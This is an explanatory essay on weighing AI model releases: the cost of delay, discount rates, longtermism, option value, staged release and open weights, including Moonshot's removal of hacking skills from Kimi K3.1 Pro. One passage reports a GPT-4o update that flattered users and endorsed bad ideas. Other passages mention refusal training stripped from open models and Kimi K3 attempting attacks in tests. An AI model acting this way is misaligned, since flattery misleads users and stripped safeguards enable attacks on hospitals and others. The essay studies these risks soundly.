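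Experiments are often the slow step in science. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. When he described the problem to an AI system called Co-Scientist, it ranked the same explanation first among five within two days, according to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines*. Having this explanation at the start would have saved the team years, but they would still have had to test it in the laboratory. In a survey by Codreanu and colleagues, 41% of scientists said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the researchers did not assess the quality of the untested hypotheses.

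Complementary investment takes longer still. A laboratory that wants to test more ideas needs equipment and staff, and a company that produces more code needs people or tools to review it. So gains on single tasks can appear well before any gain in national productivity. The economist Alex Imas, who keeps a running review of the evidence, did not see signs of an AI effect in aggregate US figures until March 2026 (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*).

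Slow adoption changes when a delay hurts people, and sometimes how much. Suppose the extra $2.4 billion a year from the example model builds up steadily over two years. During the six-month delay, users lose only $0.15 billion, because few of them would have been making full use of the model yet. But the delay pushes back every later stage of adoption, so two and a half years after the original release date they have lost the full $1.2 billion. The loss is smaller if a successor makes the model obsolete before then. If the successor arrives a year after the original date, and people adopt the successor just as quickly with or without the delay, the total loss is $0.45 billion.

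### Lost benefits and postponed ones

Some benefits are lost permanently if they don't come in time. A volunteer who spends a weekend on work the example model could have done in an hour does not get the weekend back, and a hospital that suffers a break-in in March gains little from a repair in June.

Other benefits are only postponed. If a delayed model leads to a new drug six months late, later patients are as well off as they would have been, but those who needed the drug during the six months go without it, and some die. Discoveries also build on each other, so a delay could push back many later ones. How much that matters depends partly on how an assessor discounts the future.

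A delay may also postpone no benefits. If a laboratory already has more good hypotheses than it can test, a model that produces more will not speed up its discoveries. The model could still help if it were better at picking which hypothesis to test first. Delaying a model's release also does not delay results that the developer gets from using it internally and publishes, such as mathematical proofs.

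### Why developers may undercount the cost of delay

The people most harmed by a delay are hard to identify. When its cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash roughly every eight days. At that rate, taking a service of that size off the road for six months would mean about 23 more such crashes. Nobody could tell which crashes the service would have prevented, but when a driverless car hits someone, the victim is easy to identify. A regulator or company that wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to wait too long. The philosopher Nick Bostrom applies similar reasoning to everyone who dies while waiting for much more advanced AI.

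A developer that measures the cost of a delay by its own lost sales would miss most of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion in benefits to American consumers with about $14 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for the companies that supply the tools. The consumer figure may be too low, because 12% of the people surveyed refused even the highest offer of $500, and going without AI for a year could cost someone more than 12 times as much as going without it for a month.

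These are good reasons to count the cost of delay carefully, but most of the figures measure the loss of having no AI at all. When a developer holds back one more general-purpose model, nearly all of its potential users still have the previous one, and often a rival's as well. A doctor who can already consult a good model loses the new one's help only in cases where it would have been right and the old one wrong. The Waymo figure avoids this problem by comparing the cars with the human drivers they might replace, but it applies to a service already tested over millions of miles. Launching an earlier version six months sooner might not have prevented 23 crashes, and could have caused others.

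The reply is much weaker where existing systems cannot do the task. If the example model is the only one that can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, *s* is close to zero for that task, and the hospitals go without the full benefit until the model is released.

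## Choosing the time horizon, the discount rate and whose interests count

Two assessors who agree on every forecast about a release can still reach opposite decisions. They may count its effects over different periods, weight later effects differently, or disagree about whether people who don't exist yet matter as much as people alive today.

### How the time horizon changes the result

Suppose releasing the example model now, instead of in six months, gains its users $1.2 billion and adds $0.4 billion of damage from attacks, all within the first year. The early release also leads rivals to test their models less carefully, which costs society $0.1 billion a year from the third year on.

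| Time horizon | Net effect of releasing now |
|---|---|
| 1 year | +$0.8 billion |
| 10 years | 0 |
| 30 years | −$2.0 billion |
| 125 years | −$11.5 billion |

The release looks good over one year and bad over 30. Over a long enough horizon, the small yearly loss outweighs any one-off gain. If the early release improved testing instead, a longer horizon would favour it.

A company planning its revenue might look ahead one product cycle, which for a leading AI model can be a few months. This leaves out most of the response from rivals and governments. For the direct effects of a capability, a better horizon is the time until a substitute arrives, because after that people would have had the capability anyway. This horizon needs to be longer than the average wait. If the average is six and a half months, as for open-weight models in cybersecurity, the chance that a substitute has arrived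 reaches 95% only after about 19 months.

An assessor can use a different time horizon for each effect. Laws and industry practices can last for decades, so their effects need a horizon as long as the law or practice lasts. Extinction is permanent, so no finite horizon covers the whole loss. In the example, the assessor would count the direct gains and attacks until a substitute arrives. They would count the weaker testing for as long as that practice survives, and would need to estimate that period separately.

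Any fixed limit is somewhat arbitrary. Since 2018, HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, has limited these calculations to 125 years, so they exclude an effect in year 126 that would have counted a year earlier.

Rapid AI progress would also fit more change into a given number of years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to do research could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years, while people and institutions would struggle to keep up. A ten-year law would then be in force through as much technological change as a hundred-year law would at the old pace. An assessor who expects this should shorten the horizon for a model's direct effects, because substitutes would arrive sooner, but not necessarily for its effects on institutions.

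### The Ramsey rule

Discounting reduces the weight of later effects gradually. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a loss that happens in *t* years counts today as the loss divided by (1 + r)^t. Economists often set the rate with a formula named after the British mathematician Frank Ramsey:

r = δ + ηg

The symbol δ (delta) stands for pure time preference, the extra weight that people's welfare gets simply for coming sooner. The symbol *g* stands for the growth rate of consumption per person, and η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone as they get richer.

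The derivation of the rule assumes that an extra dollar gives a person satisfaction in proportion to 1/c^η, where *c* is how much that person already consumes. If η is 1, someone who consumes twice as much gets half as much satisfaction from the dollar, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. After *t* years of growth, people consume (1 + g)^t times as much as today, so an extra dollar gives them 1/(1 + g)^(ηt) times as much satisfaction. Pure time preference then multiplies the weight of that satisfaction by 1/(1 + δ)^t. When the rates are small, multiplying the two factors gives almost the same result as discounting at δ + ηg.

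Climate economists argued for a long time over which numbers to use. Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government used a δ of 0.1%, an η of 1 and growth of 1.3%, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5%, an η of 2 and growth of 2%, which gives 5.5%. A $10 billion loss in 50 years counts as about $5 billion today at Stern's rate and about $0.7 billion at Nordhaus's.

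Stern thought it wrong to care less about people just because they live later. His 0.1% rate allows only for the chance that humanity will not survive to experience the effects. Nordhaus wanted a rate that matched the returns people earn on investments. He reasoned that when a climate project returns less than an ordinary investment, future people would be better off if today's generation made the ordinary investment and left them the proceeds. That argument is weaker when money cannot repair the harm or when nobody sets the money aside.

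Pure time preference explains only 1.4 points of the 4.1-point gap between the two rates. The rest comes from growth and η. If δ were zero and Nordhaus's other numbers stayed the same, the rate would still be 4%, and the $10 billion loss would count as about $1.4 billion.

Discounting also keeps the total for the example model's early release finite when there is no time limit. That total is a net loss of about $6.1 billion at a discount rate of 1.4% and $0.8 billion at 5.5%.

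### What changes if AI speeds up growth

If AI raised growth to 10% a year, Stern's δ and η would give a discount rate of 10.1%. The $10 billion loss in 50 years would count as about $80 million, and the early release of the example model would roughly break even. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) uses growth rates between 5% and 40% for an economy that AI has fully automated. At 30% growth, the same loss would count as about $19,000.

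The loss shrinks because 50 years of 10% growth would make people about 117 times as rich, so an extra dollar would matter very little to them. This holds only for people who share in the growth. If the loss fell on people whose incomes had not risen, only the δ of 0.1% would apply, and the $10 billion would count as about $9.5 billion. An assessor who expects AI to enrich some people far more than others therefore needs to forecast who would bear the loss.

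The argument also does not apply to lost lives. A rich person gets less from an extra dollar than a poor person does, but not less from an extra year of life. For this reason, HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) leaves out the growth term when discounting health effects. Under that guidance, a benefit 50 years from now keeps about 20% of its weight if it is money and about 50% if it is health. The remaining discount on health comes from pure time preference and an allowance for catastrophes. With Stern's δ alone, 100 deaths 50 years from now would count as about 95 deaths today.

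Extinction also differs from a loss of consumption in that it would leave nobody to enjoy the growth. Growiec and Prettner compare a world that grows by 1.75% a year with one in which AI runs the economy and growth is 30% a year, but humanity might die out immediately. In their model, an ideal planner with a pure time preference of 3% would accept a chance of extinction of up to about 45% for the faster growth if η is 1, about 0.28% if η is 1.5, and about 0.001% if η is 2.

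When η is above 1, the satisfaction people can get from consumption has an upper limit, so even enormous wealth cannot make up for more than a small chance of losing everything. A higher η makes losses to rich people count for less, but it also makes a gamble with extinction harder to justify. The exact percentages depend on strong assumptions, such as treating death as no worse than living at bare subsistence. They also apply to handing the whole economy to AI, a far bigger step than releasing one model.

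Valuing the future more can make this planner either less or more cautious, depending on η. With an η of 1, lowering pure time preference from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable chance of immediate extinction from 45% to 88%, because the planner gives more weight to the wealth that would follow survival. With an η of 1.5, the same change lowers it from 0.28% to 0.08%.

### Uncertainty about the discount rate

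Nobody knows how fast the economy will grow over the next century, so nobody knows the right discount rate. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that an assessor who is unsure of the rate should average the present values that the possible rates produce, not the rates themselves. The effective discount rate then falls as the horizon gets longer.

Suppose discount rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely. With continuous compounding, a dollar due in 10 years is worth about 90 cents today at 1% and 50 cents at 7%. The average is 70 cents, which corresponds to a single rate of about 3.6%. A dollar due in 100 years is worth about 37 cents at 1% and less than a tenth of a cent at 7%. The average is 18 cents, which corresponds to a rate of about 1.7%. The 7% case adds almost nothing to the average over 100 years, so the lower rate largely determines the result.

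This weakens the effect of possible AI-driven growth. If growth rates of 1.3% and 10% are equally likely, the $10 billion loss has a present value of $5 billion at the lower rate and $80 million at the higher rate, or about $2.5 billion on average. An even chance of very fast growth therefore halves the present value of the loss but does not make it negligible.

The effective rate falls much only if the uncertainty is about something lasting. If growth is high in some years and low in others, the differences mostly cancel out over a century. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) tested this with British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. The ordinary ups and downs in the data did not produce a substantial decline, but allowing for a possible long period of slower growth lowered the rate by 0.75 percentage points over 100 years. AI might permanently change growth, so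 there is a good case for using declining rates in a release assessment.

Christian Gollier, another economist, objected that averaging future values instead of present ones makes the effective rate rise with time. He and Weitzman later resolved the conflict by accounting for how much people value money in each possible future, and agreed that the rate should decline if the uncertainty persists.

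### What governments use

Since 2003, Britain has used declining discount rates, which are lower for more distant years. HM Treasury's February 2026 guidance used a starting rate of 3.5%, made up of 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for growth. Freeman and Groom then reviewed the rates and found the growth figure out of date because it was based on data from 1949 to 1999. In November, the University of York (2026) reported that the government had cut the headline rate to 3%. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

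| Years ahead | February 2026 guidance | Review's recommendation | Review's rate for disaster protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 31–75 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
| 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |

Each rate applies only to the years in its row. A loss in year 50 is discounted at the first rate for 30 years and at the second rate for the other 20.

The review's lower rates are for projects that help most when society is in serious trouble, such as preparing for pandemics. An extra dollar is worth more to people in a disaster, so protection against disasters deserves more weight. Preventing a $10 billion loss 50 years from now is worth about $2.5 billion today at the review's standard rates and about $5.2 billion at the lower rates. The lower rates would apply to safeguards against an AI-designed pandemic but not to safeguards against routine break-ins, because break-ins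 cause much the same damage in good times and bad.

American guidance puts less weight on distant effects. In 2025, the Trump administration brought back the 2003 version of Circular A-4, the federal instructions for evaluating regulations, which has agencies calculate results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. At 7%, a $10 billion loss in 50 years counts as about $0.34 billion today.

None of these schedules suits a release that could change the growth rate or the chance of a global catastrophe. The 1% allowance for catastrophes in the British rate, for example, assumes that the project does not affect the danger. If a release raises the danger, the assessor has to estimate that harm separately. For projects that could transform the economy, Freeman and Groom recommend estimating people's welfare directly instead of using a standard discount rate. They also recommend publishing the undiscounted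 effects of long projects year by year, so that people can judge whether the result is fair to later generations. A developer could do the same for a release with little effort.

### People who may never exist

A discount rate sets how much later effects count, but it doesn't settle whose lives count. The person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist or will exist whatever the developer chooses. The impersonal view also counts people who will exist only if the developer makes a particular choice. The two views differ most about extinction. Both treat it as terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the impersonal view also counts the loss of all the good lives that would have followed.

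The person-affecting view is intuitive, because people who never exist cannot suffer or feel deprived. But even ordinary long-term choices affect who will exist. A major technology changes whom people meet and when they have children, so within a century or two almost no one alive would have existed without it. Suppose a release leaves the world of 2200 with worse institutions. On a strict version of the view, the release has not harmed anyone living then, because they would not have existed without it. Many people find this hard to accept, and the philosopher Derek Parfit called it the non-identity problem.

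The impersonal view also has an awkward implication. If extra good lives always make the world better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Some impersonal theories avoid it, for example by counting average quality of life instead of the total, but they have other problems.

Whether a developer should release a model can depend on which of the two views it takes. Suppose a developer has a model that designs new drugs but could also help someone design a pathogen. Releasing it now instead of a year later would save 100,000 people who are alive today, but would raise the chance of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the added risk equals 83,000 expected deaths. On the person-affecting view, the developer should release the model now, because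 that saves 17,000 more people than it is expected to kill.

On the impersonal view, the developer also has to count the people who would never live. If humanity could otherwise expect 100 trillion future lives, a risk of 1 in 100,000 means a billion fewer lives on average, so the developer should wait. Waiting is still better for any expected number above 1.7 billion, which is about 13 years of births at the current rate.

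If the added risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected deaths among people alive today would rise to 830,000, and waiting would be better on both views. An assessor can therefore calculate the result on each view first and argue about the philosophy only if the two views lead to different decisions.

### Strong longtermism

Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of what people do today is its effect on the far future. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the best-known argument for it in *The case for strong longtermism*. They claim the argument would still hold if the far future began as late as 100 years from now. Thornley's *Summary* sets out their reasoning and the figures behind it.

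Their argument begins with the number of people who might live in the future. The Earth should remain habitable for about a billion years. If humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting that long, with ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is at least 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, because humanity might settle in space or create digital minds. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that these numbers require the risk of extinction to become very low and stay low. If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect only about four more full centuries, or 40 billion lives.

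The argument also requires that future lives count, whenever they occur and whoever lives them. Someone who holds the person-affecting view, or discounts future welfare at even 1% a year, can reject this. Greaves and MacAskill reply that longtermism does not depend on preventing extinction, because people might also influence a superintelligent AI's values and so reduce the chance of a future full of bad lives. They think this matters on any plausible moral view. This is a good reply to someone who merely doubts that creating happy people is good, but it does not answer someone who discounts future welfare, or who holds the strict view that nobody can harm people who owe their existence to the choice.

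The case for longtermism also requires that people today can predictably improve the far future. For example, a $250 billion programme to strengthen health systems might reduce the risk of extinction in the next century by 1 in 2.2 million. With 10^24 expected future lives, the programme would add about 200 million lives per $100, compared with 0.025 lives saved by the best charities that help people now. With 100 trillion expected lives, it would add only about 0.018 per $100, slightly less than the charities. The case for longtermism in this example therefore depends heavily on space settlement or digital minds. Critics also doubt that anyone can foresee such distant effects.

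Finally, the argument relies on expected value, the size of each outcome multiplied by its probability. Critics call this fanatical when the probability is tiny. It could lead a developer to withhold a medical model that would certainly save thousands of people because of a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing extinction. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most pressing objections. They answer that the alternatives to expected value also have implausible consequences, and that the relevant probabilities may not be so small. One of their examples is spending $1 billion on AI safety for a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That chance is small, but not very different from risks that governments already pay to reduce.

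Even if an action has the best effects, people may not have a duty to take it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people should choose the action with much better effects when it requires little sacrifice from them and breaks no serious moral rule. Donating to prevent pandemics meets these conditions, but withholding a useful model may not, because much of the burden falls on people who go without it and have not agreed to do so.

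Even if the whole argument succeeds, it may apply to few decisions. Thorstad argues that for most choices, the expected long-term benefits do not outweigh the short-term effects. Greaves and Tarsney similarly argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments support only a minimal form of longtermism. A longtermist assessing the example model would therefore need a specific reason to expect a lasting effect, such as evidence that its release would change how the whole industry tests models. Without one, the decision should probably rest on the near-term benefits and attacks, even for someone who gives future people full weight.

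## Valuing the ability to reverse a release

A developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so waiting keeps open the choice of whether to release. Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open "option value". Evaluators who only add up expected benefits and harms leave out this value, and may therefore approve an irreversible release too early.

### The argument from 1974

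The idea comes from decisions about land. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed whether to develop a wilderness when development is permanent and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a similar problem, whether to build a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Analysts usually replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average and approved a project if the total was positive. This rule approves too many irreversible projects, even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

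Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in a form that needs only two quantities. Let X be next year's value if the project goes ahead and Y its value if the project does not. Then

option value = E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y])

where E means the average over all the possibilities and max means the larger of the two. The first term describes someone who finds out which is larger before choosing. The second describes someone who has to choose using averages alone. The first can never be smaller, because people with more information can always make the choice they would have made without it.

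A positive option value does not always justify holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the usual argument for caution fails when people are very unwilling to accept less now to get more later.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the example model can publish its weights now or in a year. Publishing now brings a benefit of 10 this year. Next year, it brings another 20 with probability 0.8, but there is a 0.2 probability that attackers turn out to gain far more than defenders, which brings a loss of 60. The developer could instead offer hosted access for a year. That brings only 6 because some users need the weights, but suppose it reveals the same information and lets the developer withdraw the model if attackers do gain far more.

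| Choice | This year | Next year, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | 10 | 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = 4 | 14 |
| Wait and learn which case is true | 0 | 0.8 × 20 = 16 | 16 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Offer hosted access, learn, then decide | 6 | 16 | 22 |

Publishing now has a positive expected value, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Waiting is still better if the developer learns which case is true in the meantime. If the developer learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a year later and has lost 10 by waiting.

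Learning is worth 12 to a developer that waits (16 minus 4), which is the option value in Fisher's formula. But waiting beats publishing now by only 2, because it gives up this year's benefit. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that environmental economists use the first measure, while investment economists use one closer to the second. An assessor who added the 12 to the 16 would count the value of learning twice.

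The comparison depends on the probability *p* of the bad case. Publishing now is worth 10 + 20(1 − *p*) − 60*p*, and waiting to learn is worth 20(1 − *p*). Waiting gives up a certain 10 to avoid a possible loss of 60, so the two options are equal when 10 = 60*p*, or *p* = 1/6. Publishing now has a positive expected value until *p* reaches 3/8, so when *p* is between 1/6 and 3/8, the release passes the ordinary test but waiting is better.

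The information gained by waiting also has to be reliable enough. Suppose a year's delay would reveal the danger in some of the bad cases, and the developer publishes whenever it has found no danger. Waiting is then better than publishing now only if the delay would reveal the danger in at least five-sixths of the bad cases. Hosted access needs to reveal it in only a third of them, because it provides some benefit in the meantime. A developer that proposes a delay should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and how.

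Option value can also be small compared with other uncertainties. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which it mattered considerably less than other valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. But in a small survey about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, people valued a year to learn more at over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup. Because there are so few studies, an assessor should not assume that option value will be the deciding factor.

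### Whether information comes from waiting or from use

In the example, the developer that waits learns the truth without anyone using the model. Developers can learn some things that way. For instance, before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI could fine-tune it to remove its refusals and measure the result. But laboratory tests can't show how quickly hospitals will install repairs, or what criminals will do with a model they can use every day.

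*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) examines how much the ability to reverse a release matters. In its model, "lab learning" reveals harm without any public use. With learning by doing, harm shows up only once people use the technology, and wider use makes it more likely that someone will notice it.

Learning from a release can justify it even when its expected value in the first year is negative. Suppose a model provides 1 unit of benefit a year but has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also causes 3 units of damage a year. The expected value of the first year is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. If the developer learns from a year of full use whether the model is harmful, and can withdraw it if so, the expected value of the second year is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, for a total of +0.4. If the developer cannot withdraw it, the second year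 is also worth −0.2, for a total of −0.4.

The table shows Gans's results on how the chance to learn should change the speed of adoption. An optimist here expects the benefits to exceed the damage, and a pessimist expects the reverse.

| Where harm shows up | If people can stop using the technology | If they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Only in use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
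| In the laboratory | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

A pessimist may adopt a technology faster when they can learn about it first, because a small trial could show that they were wrong. Without any chance to learn, they would never adopt it.

These results help explain why economists disagree about slowing AI down. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society does best to adopt a new technology gradually, typically starting slowly and speeding up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. Gans points out that an earlier version of their model assumed that people learn about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Someone who thinks most of the important risks will appear only in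 use has less reason to accept their conclusion.

Both kinds of learning probably matter for powerful AI. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines them in one model. The model allows for side effects that become visible only after wide use and enough time, and for a company that ignores some of the harm it does to others or keeps more than its share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know what the company knows or wants. In this setting, the rule with the best guaranteed result for society is a limit on how far the company can scale up the technology in each period, which the regulator raises as evidence comes in. The company may go more slowly than the limit. The rule is harder to apply than it sounds, because the regulator still has to work out how fast it would scale up if it were in control of the technology.

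### The case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is a form of staged release in which the developer uses the results of each step to decide on the next. A developer could give the example model to a few hundred users, look for misuse, improve the safeguards and then admit more people. This produces some benefit and some information while the developer can still change course, which is also why the limited release does best in the worked example.

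An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what a developer can learn from a release it can reverse. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company's tests had not specifically measured flattery, and a trial with a small share of users had looked good. Complaints appeared within days, and OpenAI began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. More laboratory testing might have caught the problem, but only if testers had thought to look for it.

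Releasing a model in steps works best for harms that are common, quick to appear and limited in size. If a harm happens once in every 100,000 uses, a trial with 10,000 uses has about a 10% chance of showing it. The chance reaches 95% after about 300,000 uses. For a harm as large as a pandemic, even one case during the trial is too many. Attackers can also make a trial look safer than it is by holding back their best methods until the model is widely available.

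A safe trial of a hosted model may provide little evidence about whether releasing its weights would be safe, because the safeguards stay in place throughout the trial. The worked example assumed that hosted access reveals everything the developer needs to know. In practice, the developer would have to combine the trial with tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss.

The developer also has to be willing to stop. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, cites a warning from earlier research that not every series of steps contains a real option. For a real option to exist, the decision-maker needs a right to stop, a limit on how much can go wrong, and a later decision that could go either way. A developer that has already promised customers the next version, or fears losing them to a rival, may have the right to stop but never use it.

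A developer's interests may also differ from the public's. Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, explains the pattern of AI releases (long quiet periods, bursts of reversible patches and rare larger changes) as good strategy for a company whose reputation is at stake. Such a company would consider harm to outsiders only to the extent that it hurt its reputation. Critics also object that the public bears risks it never agreed to. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call each new open-weight model an "uncontrolled experiment on the public" unless safeguards and standards improve substantially. This objection is weaker for a small trial with informed volunteers, but an attack on a hospital would still harm patients who never volunteered.

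### How reversible each form of release is

Reversibility is a matter of degree. The OECD gives the example of a cleared forest that may grow back and look much the same but have a different ecology. The developer of an AI model can likewise undo some effects of a release but not others.

| Step | What the developer can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nearly everything, by switching the model off | Published results and any stolen weights |
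| Access for selected partners | Their access | What they have learned or built |
| Hosted public access | Access, although users may object | Users' dependence, imitations, completed attacks |
| Open weights | Nothing already published; it can only hold back later versions | Every copy of the file |
| Public demonstration | Nothing | The knowledge that it can be done |

Hosted access sits in the middle, and how easily a developer can withdraw it depends partly on the users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users protested, some because they had built their work around the older model and others because they had become attached to it as a companion. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. The company said only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day by then, but ChatGPT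 has hundreds of millions of users, so that could still be hundreds of thousands of people.

OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off permanently in August, so the obstacle was commercial and human. That obstacle could matter more in an emergency, because a company may hesitate to withdraw a dangerous model that people love or rely on. People also grow more dependent on a model over time, which is a reason to look for problems early and keep a good alternative running. For example, most of the developers in Hua's study could fall back on an older Anthropic model when they lost access to Claude Fable 5.

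Rivals that train on a hosted model's outputs can keep part of its capability after the developer withdraws the model. According to The Decoder, the American science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. If he is right, withdrawing Fable would not remove the capability Kimi K3 gained from it.

An assessor can include the losses that remain after a withdrawal in the calculation. In the worked example, offering hosted access beat waiting by 6. If withdrawing the model in the bad case still left a loss of 20, the value of hosted access would fall by 4, to 18, and it would remain the best choice. If the remaining loss reached 30, half the loss from open weights, hosted access would be worth no more than waiting.

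Developers cannot take back open weights once they release them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this as a reason for delaying gpt-oss a second time in July 2025, Silicon UK reported. After OpenAI published the model, hundreds of versions without its safeguards appeared, according to Özcan and colleagues. The harm from an old open model may still shrink as better models replace it and people repair the security flaws it can find. But some hospital equipment may go unrepaired for years, and Britain's AI Security Institute warns of "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" from the growing cyber skills of open models.

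A demonstration is the hardest step to reverse, because a developer cannot make rivals forget that something works. In September 2024, OpenAI showed that its o1 model answered hard questions better when it reasoned for longer, but kept the weights and most details of the method private. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, a comparable reasoning model, and credited o1 with introducing the approach. DeepSeek might have found it anyway, but knowing that an approach works helps a company decide where to spend its money. The developer of the example model should therefore count the announcement as a separate step with its own effects, even if it gives nobody access.

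### What developers do before publishing weights

Before publishing weights, a developer can try to reduce the model's dangerous abilities. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, after noticing during development that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company traced this to security material in the training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

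Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model gets the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. The uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released model 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The uncut version gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, which had solved 33.3%. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

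The effect is small, probably because general coding skill is most of what an attacker needs. Removing knowledge still has an advantage over training a model to refuse, because users can easily undo refusal training in an open-weight model. Kimi K3's safeguards did not even stop it from attempting attacks in tests by CAISI and its British counterpart. Someone could try to restore the missing skill by training K3.1 Pro on hacking material, and Moonshot's comparison does not measure how hard that would be.

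The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot aims not to publish weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability. The release of K3.1 Pro seems acceptable by that standard. ITHome's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7 on ExploitBench, another test of exploiting flaws, while three leading closed models scored between 83 and 100. The older open model GLM-5.3 scored 54.4. But a hosted model with safeguards is not a full substitute for open weights, so a somewhat weaker open model can still give attackers something new. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's own test, which is better evidence than the closed models' scores that K3.1 Pro added little for that kind of task.

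Moonshot AI also released Kimi K3.1 Pro in two steps. It opened hosted access on 23 October 2026 and promised that day, in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, to release the weights by 4 November. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that it met that date. Twelve days is long enough to notice an obvious fault but too short to learn much about misuse, and a public promise makes it harder to withhold the weights if a problem appears.

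Other Chinese developers have also taken precautions. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Alibaba launched its latest flagship without publishing the weights. Zhipu AI warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published GLM-5.3. China's government had meanwhile proposed banning exports of AI tools that could attack critical infrastructure, so the later steps may owe as much to expected regulation as to the companies' own view of the risk.

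### When withholding is irreversible

A developer that withholds a model can usually release it later, but it cannot recover the lost time. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where delaying action avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. When waiting also risks irreversible losses, option value does not automatically favour it.

Withholding an AI model can cause permanent losses, most clearly the deaths that the model would have prevented. It can also miss a temporary opportunity. If the example model finds flaws that attackers don't yet know about, maintainers have a head start on repairs that ends when a rival publishes a similar model. Restriction may also leave only a few companies or governments with powerful AI for long enough to entrench their control, so that a later release would no longer restore the balance.

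Even modest losses of this kind can make waiting worse than publishing the weights immediately. In the worked example, waiting to learn was worth 16 because the developer still had an 80% chance of a benefit of 20 in the second year. Suppose that attackers break into some systems during the delay and the benefit falls to 17. Waiting is then worth 13.6, slightly less than the 14 from publishing immediately. The two options are equal when the later benefit is 17.5, so losing one-eighth of that benefit cancels the advantage of waiting. Hosted access would avoid much of this loss, because maintainers could start repairs in the first year.

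## Deciding how long to wait when risk falls over time

Delaying a dangerous AI system gives researchers time to make it safer, but people keep suffering from problems it could have solved. Philosophers and economists have modelled this choice for AI far more powerful than the example model. In their models, a failed launch could kill everyone, and a successful one could cure most diseases or make people many times richer. The best waiting time ranges from zero to several decades, depending mainly on what people would gain and how quickly the danger falls.

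### Launching now or never

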